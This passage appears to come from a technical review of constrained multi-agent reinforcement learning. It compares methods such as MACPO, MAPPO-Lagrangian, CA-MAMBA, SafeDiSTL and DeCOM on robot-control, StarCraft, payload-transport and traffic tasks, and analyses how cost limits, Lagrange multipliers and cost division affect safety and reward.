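*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a collection of safety tasks and SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. In the multi-agent speed tasks, several agents share control of one robot. They earn more reward by moving faster, but each step above a speed threshold incurs a cost of 1, and the expected cost of an episode must not exceed 25. Reward and cost therefore conflict, unlike in Gu and colleagues' corridor, where walking down the middle was both safe and rewarding.

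The table shows reward first and cost second.

| Robot | MAPPO (no limit) | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2x4 | 4,260 / 894 | 2,423 / 0.0 | 2,169 / 3.4 |
| Ant 4x2 | 4,309 / 950 | 2,171 / 0.0 | 2,172 / 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah 2x3 | 5,058 / 976 | 1,751 / 0.3 | 2,470 / 32.1 |
| HalfCheetah 6x1 | 5,062 / 981 | 1,439 / 0.6 | 1,831 / 9.3 |
| Hopper 3x1 | 2,115 / 565 | 1,002 / 0.0 | 461 / 25.8 |
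| Humanoid (9 and 8 joints) | 975 / 159 | 527 / 21.0 | 512 / 32.5 |
| Swimmer 2x1 | 40 / 102 | 28 / 59.7 | −4 / 20.8 |
| Walker2d 2x3 | 2,691 / 575 | 1,619 / 0.3 | 714 / 30.2 |

Both constrained methods removed most of the speeding. MACPO still ended above the limit on four of the eight tasks, and MAPPO-Lagrangian on one, where its cost was more than twice the limit. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms stayed within the limit on the speed tasks, but these figures contradict that. The results come from only ten evaluation rounds, so MACPO's cost of 25.8 on Hopper could be above the limit by chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the three costs above 30.

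The same paper has results for single agents that control a whole robot, a comparison missing from Gu and colleagues' experiments. CPO, the single-agent method behind MACPO, stayed within the limit on all six robots and earned more reward than MACPO on each. This suggests that dividing control of a robot among agents makes the constrained problem harder, but the unconstrained methods had trouble with divided robots too. On the Humanoid, a single agent without a limit earned 9,118, against 975 for MAPPO. The single-agent methods also used larger batches of data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the constraint.

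SafePO's settings may also explain the "Lagrangian coefficient" of 0.78 that Gu and colleagues left undefined. Ji and colleagues list 0.78 as the learning rate for the multiplier, which starts at 0.00001. If Gu and colleagues used the number the same way, five steps could have raised a multiplier from zero to almost 4, enough for a strong penalty even if the multiplier was reset at every turn. The two papers share an author, Yaodong Yang, so a common convention is plausible.

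### Robots that have not learned to move

Shmueli and Shperberg ran SafePO's versions of both methods on three of these tasks, with the library's own settings and the limit of 25. They ran each method three times on each task, except for MACPO on HalfCheetah, which they ran twice. Their paper is a preprint that proposes a competing method, CA-MAMBA. The table again shows reward and then cost.

| Robot | Method | After 1 million steps | After 10 million steps |
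|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2x4 | MACPO | 268 / 0.2 | 798 / 10.5 |
| Ant 2x4 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 439 / 0.1 | 1,580 / 1.4 |
| Ant 4x2 | MACPO | 374 / 0.3 | 1,287 / 23.6 |
| Ant 4x2 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 562 / 0.3 | 1,866 / 0.1 |
| HalfCheetah 2x3 | MACPO | 207 / 0.0 | 1,374 / 22.0 |
| HalfCheetah 2x3 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 791 / 0.2 | 1,141 / 0.0 |

After a million steps, every cost is close to zero because none of the robots had yet learned to move fast enough to speed.

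MACPO's cost then rose towards the limit as its robots learned to move. A constrained method should behave this way when speed earns reward, but it leaves little room for error. On Ant 4x2, the three runs had a mean cost of 23.6 and a standard deviation of 6.0, so at least one run must have had a cost of about 27 or more. The two HalfCheetah runs must have ended at about 19 and 25. In Ji and colleagues' test of the same robot, MACPO earned much more reward, 2,470, and exceeded the limit.

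MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed far below the limit of 25 in all three tasks. Shmueli and Shperberg also trained it with limits of 0.2 on Ant 2x4, 1 on Ant 4x2 and 5 on HalfCheetah. After ten million steps it met all three, with rewards of 1,549, 1,723 and 1,138. These were almost the same as under the limit of 25, so it had gained little from being allowed to speed for 25 steps. MACPO exceeded the tighter limits on both Ant tasks, with costs of 1.2 and 3.4, and its cost on HalfCheetah was exactly 5.0.

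Both methods earned lower rewards here than in Ji and colleagues' tests on the same three robots, although the code came from the same library. They may have needed more than ten million training steps. Shmueli and Shperberg also took their figures from training episodes, in which agents still explore, which could have lowered the rewards.

Reporting another measure alongside cost makes inactivity easier to spot. *SB-TRPO* (2025) set the cost limit to zero for its comparison methods in single-agent robot tasks. It separately marks results with negative reward and those with a safety probability below 50%.

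### What a lost battle costs

In the StarCraft tasks, each allied unit is an agent that observes only its surroundings, and the game's script controls the enemy. Maps are named after the units on each side. On 8m, eight marines fight eight marines, and on 2s_vs_1sc, two stalkers (ranged units) attack one defensive structure.

Shmueli and Shperberg add 1 to the team's cost for each unit it loses. If the episode ends while enemies remain and no unit died on the final step, they also add 1 for each surviving unit. This keeps a team from getting zero cost by running away until time runs out. Eight marines that hide for the whole battle incur a cost of 8, the same as if all eight had died.

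This ties cost closely to winning. A team of N units pays about N for each battle it doesn't win, so if it wins a share w of its battles and loses k units in an average win, its expected cost is roughly

N(1 − w) + wk

With three marines and a limit of 1, the team has to win at least two thirds of its battles, even if it never loses a marine in a win. A limit of 0 requires it to win every battle without losing a marine.

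Shmueli and Shperberg's other StarCraft cost, for units that move too close together, has no such penalty, so a team can keep its cost low without winning battles. After a million steps under it, MACPO had won no battles on seven of ten maps, with a cost of 1.5 or less on all of them.

### MACPO under a zero limit

Shmueli and Shperberg ran tests on twelve maps under the casualty cost, setting the limit on each map to zero in some runs and to 1 or 4 in others. The next table shows some of the results after five million steps, with the cost followed by the share of battles won.

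| Map | Higher limit | MACPO, limit 0 | MACPO, higher limit | MAPPO-Lagrangian, limit 0 | MAPPO-Lagrangian, higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 1 | 2.00 / 0% | 0.16 / 99% | 0.11 / 100% | 0.10 / 100% |
| 3m | 1 | 3.00 / 0% | 0.27 / 100% | 0.02 / 100% | 0.02 / 100% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 1 | 3.00 / 0% | 0.82 / 82% | 0.01 / 100% | 0.01 / 100% |
| 2s3z | 4 | 5.00 / 0% | 1.94 / 93% | 0.28 / 99% | 0.18 / 99% |
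| 8m | 4 | 8.00 / 0% | 8.00 / 0% | 0.90 / 100% | 1.10 / 99% |
| 3s_vs_4z | 1 | 3.00 / 0% | 3.00 / 0% | 3.00 / 0% | 3.00 / 0% |

With a limit of zero, MACPO incurred the maximum cost and won no battles on ten of the twelve maps. On three of the ten, the averages include runs that stopped early, some after little more than two million steps. On four of the ten, including 2s_vs_1sc and 3m, MACPO learned to win when the limit was higher, so the stricter limit led to more casualties.

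MACPO's recovery step may explain part of this. A team that loses even one unit exceeds a cost limit of zero, and if no small update can bring its predicted cost back within the limit, MACPO reduces cost and ignores reward. But a team that never wins has the same total cost whatever it does, so the cost data provide little information about which actions would help. The reward, which gives credit for damage and kills, would be a much better guide.

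This can't be the whole explanation, because an untrained team on 3m has a cost of 3 and so also starts above a limit of 1. The settings for MACPO include an unexplained "Safety γ" of 0.2. If this is the discount factor for cost, and the program compares discounted cost with the limit, a unit lost five steps later has a weight of only 0.0003. Most future losses would then add almost nothing to the discounted cost, so a team that always loses would meet a limit of 1, and the program would train it for reward. The same team would still exceed a limit of zero. Shmueli and Shperberg don't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for 8m, where MACPO never won even with a limit of 4.

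The implementation may also have contributed to MACPO's poor results. Gu and colleagues designed MACPO for continuous control, and Shmueli and Shperberg used an adaptation for discrete actions whose code is separate from that of CA-MAMBA. The adaptation can learn some battles under a zero cost limit, since it won 99% of them on both 2m_vs_1z and bane_vs_bane. Running it without a cost limit would show whether it can learn the others. MACPO also did badly in *SafeDiSTL*'s payload task, where it reached no goals and met the shared constraint in fewer than 10% of cases.

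MAPPO-Lagrangian keeps reward in its objective however high the cost is, and it won at least 97% of battles on nine of the twelve maps and almost none on the other three. It met eight of the twelve higher limits, compared with five for MACPO. It met the zero limit on only one map, 2m_vs_1z, because elsewhere it lost a unit now and then. On 3m its average cost was 0.02, or about one lost unit in fifty battles, which is a very different failure from losing every battle.

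### CA-MAMBA's imagined battles

CA-MAMBA (cost-aware MAMBA) adds a cost limit to MAMBA, a method in which agents learn partly from a simulator they trained themselves. This is meant to reduce the number of steps they take in the real environment, where each step may be slow, expensive or dangerous. In these tests the "real" environment was itself a simulation, either StarCraft or the robot simulator.

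After each real episode, the program trains the learned simulator on stored episodes to predict each agent's observations and cost, and the reward. It then uses the simulator to generate 14 steps from stored situations, including rewards and costs. The agents update their policies on these simulated steps, using the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage. The program repeats this four times per real episode, generating new steps each time.

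The multiplier λ, by contrast, follows measured cost. After each of the four rounds it changes by

0.00001 × (cost of the latest real episode − limit)

and it can't fall below zero. The program rescales both advantages to a standard deviation of 1 before combining them. A price of 1 therefore gives typical differences in cost the same weight as typical differences in reward.

### Six ways to price a lost marine

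Shmueli and Shperberg tested six rules for setting the Lagrange multiplier on the 8m map, with a cost limit of zero and three runs per rule. Every run trained the same learner for 100,000 steps. The last column estimates the units lost per won battle, assuming that all 8 units are lost in every battle not won.

| Rule | Cost | Battles won | Final price | Losses per win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No price | 5.28 | 63% | 0 | 3.7 |
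| Multiplier set from imagined cost | 2.49 | 95% | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| Multiplier set from measured cost | 2.05 | 95% | 0.54 | 1.7 |
| Fixed price of 1 | 1.75 | 97% | 1 | 1.6 |
| Fixed price of 5 | 8.00 | 0% | 5 | – |
| PID control | 8.00 | 0% | 8.28 | – |

Penalizing casualties made the team both safer and better at winning. By the formula above, raising the win rate from 63% to 97% lowers the cost by about 1.5 if the team loses 3.7 units per win, or by about 2.2 if it loses 1.6. Winning more often therefore accounts for roughly half of the reduction in cost from 5.28 to 1.75, and losing fewer units in wins accounts for the rest. Because a defeat has a cost of 8, penalizing casualties also rewards winning, so 8m is a weak test of whether agents can give up reward for safety.

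The learned multiplier λ rose slowly. A battle on 8m lasts about 33 steps, so 100,000 steps contain about 3,000 battles. At the final cost of 2.05, each battle would raise λ by only 0.00004 × 2.05, or about 0.00008, so going from 0.54 to 1 would take about 5,600 more battles, nearly twice as many as in the whole run. But that cost is within run-to-run variation of the 1.75 reached with a fixed multiplier, so the slow rise may have done little harm on this map.

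Setting the multiplier too high was much worse. Shmueli and Shperberg tested PID control, the multiplier rule that Stooke and colleagues proposed, with a weight of 1 on the current excess cost. A cost of 8 therefore set the multiplier to about 8 within the first 600 steps. The agents learned to avoid combat until time ran out, which again incurred a cost of 8 and kept the multiplier at that level. A fixed multiplier of 5 led to the same behaviour.

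Hiding doesn't reduce the total cost of an episode, but it probably seemed to for agents that couldn't win yet, because fighting leads to losses within a few steps, while the cost for survivors is added only at the end. The penalty on cost was too high before the agents had learned the value of winning.

This is evidence against one set of PID gains more than against PID control, because Shmueli and Shperberg had chosen the gains for the robot tasks. In Ji and colleagues' single-agent tests, where the weight on the current excess was only 0.1, agents trained with PID control spent less time far above the limit than those trained with an ordinary multiplier, and earned similar reward. They also warn that a high starting multiplier can prevent agents from completing the task, which matches the result for a fixed multiplier of 5.

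### The same prices on a running robot

HalfCheetah is a better test of the trade-off between reward and safety, since running faster earns reward but eventually becomes unsafe. With no penalty on cost, CA-MAMBA's average cost was about 400 in one set of runs and 474 in another. With a limit of 5, the learned multiplier left a cost of 18.2, and only one of three runs ended within the limit. Fixing the multiplier at 1 kept all six runs within the limit, with almost the same reward.

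The learned multiplier rose late because its step size was small. Starting from almost zero, it can reach 1 only after the team has exceeded the limit by a total of 25,000. A run of a million steps has about 1,000 episodes, so to reach 1 by the end, the robot would have to speed for an average of 25 more steps per episode than allowed. When Shmueli and Shperberg started the multiplier at 1, with the same step size, the average cost was 4.0 and two of three runs met the limit.

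Updating the multiplier faster can reduce reward unnecessarily. The tenfold larger step that brought the cost under a limit of 5 also cut reward from 2,527 to 1,149 when the limit was 25, which the smaller step had already met.

These comparisons are noisy. The limit doesn't affect training when the multiplier is fixed, so the runs with a multiplier fixed at 1 under limits of 5 and 25 are repeats of the same experiment. The four sets of three runs had average rewards of 1,954, 1,985, 2,282 and 1,905, so a difference of 300 between two rules could be chance. The 25% loss of reward from the faster multiplier under the limit of 5 is also uncertain. Shmueli and Shperberg had run two of the three slower-multiplier runs twice, and with the earlier pair the loss would have been only 10%.

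The differences in cost are large enough to matter, particularly between no penalty and a penalty weight of 1. But a fixed weight doesn't adjust to the cost limit, so a designer would have to find a new weight for each limit. At a weight of 1, average costs ranged from 0.6 to 2.7 across the four sets, which meets a limit of 5 but would break a limit of 0.2.

### Where CA-MAMBA breaks its limits

On Ant 2x4 with a limit of 25, CA-MAMBA's agents didn't speed for the first 400,000 steps, and the multiplier stayed at zero. They then learned to run faster, and the average cost rose to 53 after 700,000 steps and 83 after 800,000. It fell to 33 and finally 17 as the multiplier rose in response.

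Over the whole run, episode costs total about 23,000, an average of 23 per episode, which is below the limit. But the episodes that broke the limit exceeded it by a total of about 14,500. The safe early episodes cancel these later violations in the average, as they do in Ding and colleagues' measure of violation. Over the same number of steps, MACPO had a lower total cost and almost no excess, but it also learned much less.

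With its standard step size, CA-MAMBA missed the tight limits on all three robots. On Ant 4x2, for example, its cost was 2.5 when the limit was 1. The larger step and PID control did not meet either of the tight Ant limits. On StarCraft, CA-MAMBA met five of the twelve higher limits after 100,000 steps and never met a limit of zero.

The learned simulator is partly responsible. Shmueli and Shperberg compared its predicted cost over 14 steps with the real cost in 18 runs, and the prediction was too low in 17 of them. On 8m, the simulator predicted 0.73, about a third below the real cost of 1.08. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, the shortfall averaged 35% across three runs but ranged from 4% to 68%.

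They prove that the difference comes only from errors in predicting the current step's cost and errors in predicting the next situation, weighted by their effect on later cost. On 8m, the predictions of current cost were accurate on average, but the simulator tended to predict next situations that were too safe. This is consistent with the table, where the multiplier set from imagined cost is low. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, the same rule for setting the multiplier ended with a cost of 87.

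The proof also gives a safety margin that a designer could subtract from the limit. If ε_c is the average error in predicted cost, ε_P the average error in the predicted probabilities of the next situation, and c_max the largest cost of one step, the margin is

13.1 ε_c + 83.2 c_max ε_P

The largest possible difference over 14 discounted steps is 13.1 c_max, so the margin becomes useless once ε_P exceeds about 0.16. The logged upper estimates of a single agent's error were mostly between 0.45 and 0.77. These estimates may be much too high, but we can't conclude from them that the margin is small enough to use.

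Setting the multiplier from measured cost avoids the need for this margin, but it can't correct every error. Shmueli and Shperberg give an example in which a safe action has no reward or cost, while an unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. If the simulator predicts zero cost for both, the agents always prefer the unsafe action. Measured cost keeps raising λ, but the behaviour never changes because λ multiplies the predicted cost difference, which is zero. They haven't measured how often the simulator misses the rare steps on which a unit dies.

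### Fewer steps, longer training and messages

After 100,000 StarCraft steps, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than both baselines in 23 of 24 combinations of map and limit. At that point each baseline had won no battles in 22 of them, so this mainly shows that CA-MAMBA learns faster. In the median combination, MAPPO-Lagrangian needed 10 to 20 times as many steps to match CA-MAMBA's cost and win rate. After five million steps, 50 times as many, MAPPO-Lagrangian was ahead of CA-MAMBA on both measures in 18 combinations.

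CA-MAMBA trained on fewer steps than MAPPO-Lagrangian, but each step took more computing time. On 8m, CA-MAMBA took about 16 hours for 100,000 steps, while MAPPO-Lagrangian took about 6 hours for a million and 33 for five million. With a fast simulator, MAPPO-Lagrangian may be the better choice for training. CA-MAMBA's advantage matters most when real steps are hard to collect, but its overshoot on the Ant would be a serious problem on a physical robot.

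CA-MAMBA's agents also exchange messages while they act, which MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian don't require. Each message contains the sender's previous action and part of its internal summary of the situation. Shmueli and Shperberg tested the robots without messages during real episodes, though the learned simulator still used messages in training. Reward changed little on Ant 4x2 and fell by 19% on Ant 2x4, which is within the variation between runs. On HalfCheetah, reward fell from 2,527 to 982 and the average cost rose from 17 to 64, with very large differences between the three runs. They did not repeat this test on StarCraft, so it is unclear how much of CA-MAMBA's lead there depends on communication.

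## Carrying a shared payload: which agent is charged for a team violation

In the StarCraft battles, each lost unit adds to a single team cost, whichever agent's mistake led to the loss. Shmueli and Shperberg's framework also lets a designer assign each agent a cost for its own events, such as collisions. But some violations can't be attributed to one agent. If three robots push a heavy load into a shelf, the crash depends on all three pushes. MACPO's theory doesn't address this problem because it gives each agent its own cost.

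Credit assignment is the problem of working out each agent's contribution, and most research on it concerns rewards. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam apply it to a team's costs.

### How equal charges can stop the load

In the paper's opening example, three warehouse robots push a load towards an obstacle. One robot needs to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. If all three are penalised equally for a crash, they can deadlock and the load stops moving.

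A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The load advances only if robots 2 and 3 both push, and it crashes if it advances without a sideways push from robot 1. At first, robots 2 and 3 each push with probability 0.9, and robot 1 pushes sideways with probability 0.1. The crash probability is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

Any of the three robots can reduce the crash probability. It falls by 0.081 if robot 1 raises its probability of pushing sideways by 0.1, or if either robot 2 or robot 3 lowers its probability of pushing by 0.1. The cost therefore doesn't distinguish between these corrections, although only robot 1's also helps the load past the obstacle.

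| Who changes | Crash | Load gets past | Load stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.190 |
| All three, by 0.6 each | 0.027 | 0.063 | 0.910 |
| Only robot 1, by 0.8 | 0.081 | 0.729 | 0.190 |

When all three robots respond equally, the team becomes safe mainly by ceasing to move the load. Robot 1 also learns less and less, because its choice affects the cost only when the load moves. The reward for delivering the load encourages the robots to keep moving it, but the penalty can outweigh that reward when the multiplier is high.

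### Charging for the worst moment

SafeDiSTL starts from a rule written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that hold over time. For the load, the rule is that it must always stay clear of the obstacles. The program measures the margin at each step, which is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the required clearance. The smallest margin in the episode is called the robustness, ρ, and the cost of the episode is

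C = max(0, −ρ)

So the cost equals the depth of the worst violation. To spread it over time, the program adds cost only when a violation is deeper than any earlier one in the same episode:

| Step | Depth of violation | Worst so far | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The new costs add up to 0.9, which is the worst depth. SafeDiSTL doesn't discount them, so a late crash adds as much cost as an early one. But a load that leans against an obstacle for 200 steps adds no more cost than one that touches it once at the same depth. After a bad crash, the team can't reduce its cost by backing away.

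Next, the program divides each new cost among the robots. The simulator's equations of motion are differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in robot i's push at step t would change the robustness of the episode. If z_i,t is the size of that derivative, the robot's weight and charge are

w_i,t = z_i,t / Σ_j z_j,t and charge_i,t = N × (new cost at t) × w_i,t

where N is the number of robots. At step 3 in the table, the new cost is 0.6. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the robots' charges are 1.26, 0.36 and 0.18. Their mean is 0.6, so the division leaves the team's average unchanged.

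An exact minimum depends on a single moment of the episode, so Zheng and colleagues compute the derivatives from a smooth approximation that also counts other moments with small margins. They still calculate the cost from the exact minimum.

Each robot's policy update uses the team's reward advantage minus λ times the advantage computed from its own charges. There is one multiplier λ for the team constraint, and it follows the undivided episode cost:

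λ ← λ + η (C − d) / d

The program keeps λ between zero and a cap. Dividing the cost changes which robots respond most to a violation, but not the team's limit. If robots also have individual constraints, each of those has its own multiplier.

### What the weights leave out

The weights measure the size of a robot's influence but not its direction. Suppose robot 1 pushes the load away from the obstacle, but too late to prevent a crash. If its push has the largest influence on the margin, robot 1 gets the largest charge even though it was helping. The cost critic can correct some of this, because the update compares a robot's charges with the critic's predictions. Zheng and colleagues list the missing direction as a limitation.

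The cost is also divided at the step when it occurs. Suppose robot 1 steers the load off course at step 10, and the load reaches the obstacle at step 40 while robot 2 is pushing. The weights at step 40 depend on what each robot's push could still change at that step. If most of the cost is assigned to robot 2, robot 1 gets little blame for its earlier push, because the update for that push counts only the later costs assigned to robot 1. In the transport task, the load has 50 times the mass of a robot, so delays between a push and its effect are likely to matter.

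An advantage of equal charging is that, averaged over enough episodes, the full team cost doesn't push an agent in any direction if its actions don't affect that cost. Individual episodes are noisy because the agent is also charged for what its teammates did. SafeDiSTL can reduce this noise by charging such an agent little, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their divided costs give a biased estimate of the team's cost gradient, a bias that more data would not remove.

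Finally, the method needs derivatives of the simulator, which are hard to get when objects collide. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating them by changing each action slightly and simulating again. With three robots, two force components each and 500 steps, an episode has 3,000 numbers to change, so the simplest version would need 3,000 extra simulations.

### Loads, networks and traffic

Zheng and colleagues compared SafeDiSTL with MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and unconstrained MAPPO. They trained each method with six seeds for the same number of simulated steps, and tested all the methods from the same set of starts.

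In the transport task, three robots push a square package past one, two or three round obstacles. Training took 15 million steps, and each test used 500 starts per seed. An episode is a safe success if the package reaches the goal and keeps a 2 cm clearance throughout. The table gives the percentages of episodes that reached the goal, that satisfied the constraint, and that did both.

| Obstacles | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
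|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 / 10.4 / 8.8 | 0.0 / 9.1 / 0.0 | 33.9 / 33.4 / 7.0 | 42.2 / 82.0 / 35.6 |
| 2 | 38.6 / 4.5 / 2.5 | 0.0 / 8.0 / 0.0 | 26.6 / 22.8 / 4.5 | 23.8 / 55.4 / 16.2 |
| 3 | 17.9 / 2.6 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 7.5 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 21.2 / 2.2 | 13.1 / 17.4 / 3.5 |

With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL did much better than the other methods. About 84% of its deliveries were safe, compared with 21% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. MAPPO-Lagrangian made even fewer safe deliveries than MAPPO because its constraint prevented more deliveries than it made safe.

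MACPO's robots never delivered the package, and with one obstacle they satisfied the constraint in only 9.1% of episodes. They can't simply have stood still, because a package that stays at its starting point should be safe.

With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL's lead almost disappears. It satisfied the constraint in 17.4% of episodes, compared with 21.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Its safe success rate was 3.5%, which is far from usable. MAPPO-Lagrangian's was 2.2%, but the standard deviations across seeds were 2.3 for SafeDiSTL and 1.0 for MAPPO-Lagrangian, so this difference could easily be chance.

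In the navigation task, four agents pass through two staggered gaps while staying in radio contact. They may relay messages, so the constraint is that the longest link in the shortest network connecting all four must never exceed 3.325 m. After 15 million steps, the safe success rates were 43.9% for SafeDiSTL, 32.8% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, 4.4% for MACPO and 0.8% for MAPPO. SafeDiSTL also reached the goal more often than MAPPO, in 72% of episodes against 51%, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to agents colliding less with the obstacles when they stay close together. But SafeDiSTL broke the constraint in 45% of episodes, slightly more often than MAPPO-Lagrangian.

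In the traffic task, six outer regions control how many vehicles they send into a shared city centre, which should hold no more than about 8,786. Under each of the three constrained methods, the centre was above this limit for less than 1% as long as under MAPPO. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as MAPPO, while MACPO completed 48% and MAPPO-Lagrangian 42%.

### Dividing the cost or redefining it

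These comparisons don't show that dividing the cost caused the improvement, because the methods differ in other ways. The baselines penalize a violation at every step instead of penalizing only new maxima. They train a separate policy for each agent, whereas SafeDiSTL's agents share one. The MAPPO-Lagrangian baseline also resets its multipliers at every agent's turn.

Zheng and colleagues ran more controlled tests with variants that charge all agents equally. In the next table, the transport and navigation columns again show percentages for goals, constraint satisfaction and safe successes. The traffic column shows completed trips and time above the limit as percentages of MAPPO's.

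| Division and cost | Transport, 1 obstacle | Navigation | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, every violating step | 0.0 / 57.7 / 0.0 | 12.6 / 90.4 / 12.0 | 39 / below 0.01 |
| Equal, new maxima only | 0.5 / 74.4 / 0.2 | 54.3 / 2.6 / 2.6 | 79 / 0.5 |
| By influence, new maxima only (SafeDiSTL) | 42.2 / 82.0 / 35.6 | 71.9 / 54.7 / 43.9 | 71 / 0.3 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the cost is divided equally or by influence. In transport, dividing it by influence raised safe successes from 0.2% to 35.6%. The team with equal charges satisfied the constraint almost as often as SafeDiSTL but hardly ever delivered the package, as expected from the deadlock example. With three obstacles, the team with equal charges satisfied the constraint in 62% of episodes but never reached the goal.

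In traffic, the gain came from the new cost definition. With regions charged equally, the new definition raised the number of trips from 39% to 79% of MAPPO's. Splitting the cost according to influence then lowered it to 71%, probably because every region can relieve the centre in the same way, by holding vehicles back, so no region needs to act very differently from the rest.

No test combined division by influence with a cost at every violating step, so we can't tell whether dividing the cost would help as much under that more common definition.

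The multiplier's update rule also had a large effect. Zheng and colleagues reran the equal-charge variants using Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps according to recent gradients, to update the multiplier. With Adam, the variant that charges only for new maxima spent as much time above the limit in traffic as MAPPO did. In transport with one obstacle, Adam raised the same variant's safe successes from 0.2% to 5.6%. They don't report results for SafeDiSTL with Adam, so its sensitivity to the update rule is unknown.

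### Dividing by numbers, turns or pairs

Other methods use the problem's structure to decide which agents should respond. *Constrained multiagent reinforcement learning for large agent population* (Ling, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studies populations in which only the number and types of agents in each place matter. For example, if twelve ships enter a shipping lane that can hold ten, it doesn't matter which twelve they are. The team can then learn from totals instead of tracking every ship's identity.

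Ling and colleagues report that standard multiplier methods do poorly in such populations because they don't identify the agents that contribute most to violations. In tests on maritime traffic and vehicle routing, their method reduced violations and needed much less data than earlier methods. But the effect of a robot's push on a shared load depends on the robot's exact position, so counting agents isn't enough for that task.

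Okawa and colleagues proposed information-sharing constrained policy optimisation (IsCPO) in 2023. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, agents update one at a time in random order, as in MACPO, but under global costs. Each agent shares information about its update so that later agents can account for its effect on the shared constraint.

In the three-robot example, this would help if robot 1 updated first, because once it had learned to push sideways, the others could keep pushing forward. But if robot 2 updated first, it could reduce the cost by stopping, and a random order doesn't favour the more useful correction. Zheng and colleagues did not test IsCPO, so they provide no evidence of how often this would happen.

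*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) divides reward and cost among pairs of agents, so the cost of a collision between agents 1 and 2 is assigned to that pair. A network estimates a reward value and a safety value for each pair, and the program multiplies the safety value by λ and adds it to the reward value. All pairs share the same network, including the 45 pairs in a team of ten.

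The agents choose actions by exchanging messages about the best total each action could lead to. This lets one car enter a junction because the other is going to wait, a dependence that QMIX's monotonic mixing can't represent. With three or more agents, the graph of all pairs contains loops, so the messages give only an approximate answer.

The designer can vary λ after training without retraining the network. In a task where three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, moderate values of λ gave 70% to 82% coverage at 93% to 99% safety. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues found that very high values could cause more collisions, because the agents moved erratically to avoid one another. The method's advantage narrowed with ten agents, and MAPPO sometimes matched its coverage, though with much more variation.

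The experiments cover only this one task, with three to ten agents. Larger teams had smaller agents, which made collisions easier to avoid. The threshold allows no collisions, so the multiplier λ could only rise during training, and it was set by hand in the tests. The results show a good trade-off, but they don't show that the method finds the right multiplier for a given limit.

The theory fits a shared load badly. Like Ding and colleagues' game, it assumes independent transitions, whereas the load's position depends on every agent's push. It also assumes strong duality for agents with independent policies, but the team from the earlier section that had to be either idle or unsafe meets the stated conditions and has a duality gap. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that the safety values describe a policy that ignores λ, so the convergence guarantees don't strictly apply to the policy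 the agents follow.

### Correcting actions before they happen

Yang, Jin and colleagues, in *DeCOM*, avoid dividing the cost explicitly. Each agent has a base policy that proposes an action b_i and shares it with its neighbours. A second policy, g_i, uses these proposals to calculate a correction, and the agent carries out

a_i = b_i + κ g_i

where κ sets the size of the correction. Training adjusts the base policies to raise the team's average reward, and the corrections to bring the team's average costs within their limits. If several costs are too high, the program reduces the one with the largest violation first.

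Each correction uses the derivative of a central cost critic with respect to agent i's action, which gives the size and direction of that action's effect on the team's cost. SafeDiSTL's weights don't include the direction, but they come from the simulator's own equations, while DeCOM depends on the critic's accuracy.

Yang and colleagues prove that the corrections approach the smallest possible violation if the base policies stay fixed, the costs are exact and the steps are small enough. The proof has limited relevance to the complete algorithm, because the base policies keep changing and ignore cost.

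The DeCOM paper tests its method on treasure collection, sensors that track moving objects, and a fleet of 500 ride-hailing vehicles simulated with data from Chengdu. The table compares DeCOM with training without constraints and with a multiplier method.

| Cost | Limit | No constraint | Multiplier | DeCOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure: unsafe region 1 | 0.6 | 0.82 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| Treasure: unsafe region 2 | 0.8 | 1.41 | 1.47 | 0.45 |
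| Treasure: unsafe region 3 | 1.0 | 2.02 | 2.38 | 0.64 |
| Treasure: unequal travel | 0 | 8.91 | 8.99 | 8.11 |
| Sensors: turning | 20 | 69.7 | 80.8 | 58.9 |
| Fleet: mismatch with demand | 90 | 100.3 | 103.2 | 89.1 |
| Fleet: unequal income | 60 | 74.6 | 82.5 | 63.0 |

DeCOM met four of the seven limits. In the sensor task, its cost was almost three times the limit. Yang and colleagues write that it satisfied both fleet constraints, but its average for unequal income was 3 above the limit. DeCOM also earned slightly more revenue than training without constraints, which suggests that matching vehicles to demand helped with both revenue and the constraints.

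The multiplier method had a higher cost than unconstrained training in every row of the table. A working cost penalty shouldn't raise cost, so this baseline was probably badly tuned or unstable. Yang and colleagues report that its training curve fluctuated heavily in the test with unsafe regions.

Sharing proposals didn't always help. In the same test, a variant whose corrections used only each agent's own observation met all three limits and earned more reward. This makes sense because an agent can avoid a fixed region without knowing what the others intend. But in the fleet, where vehicles compete for the same passengers, the version that shared proposals had lower costs and higher revenue.

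### Charging the agent that can adjust most cheaply

The agent with the most influence on a violation isn't always the one that should change its behavior. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes two delivery robots that meet in a narrow corridor. Either can yield, but one carries an urgent package, so the team does better if the other waits.

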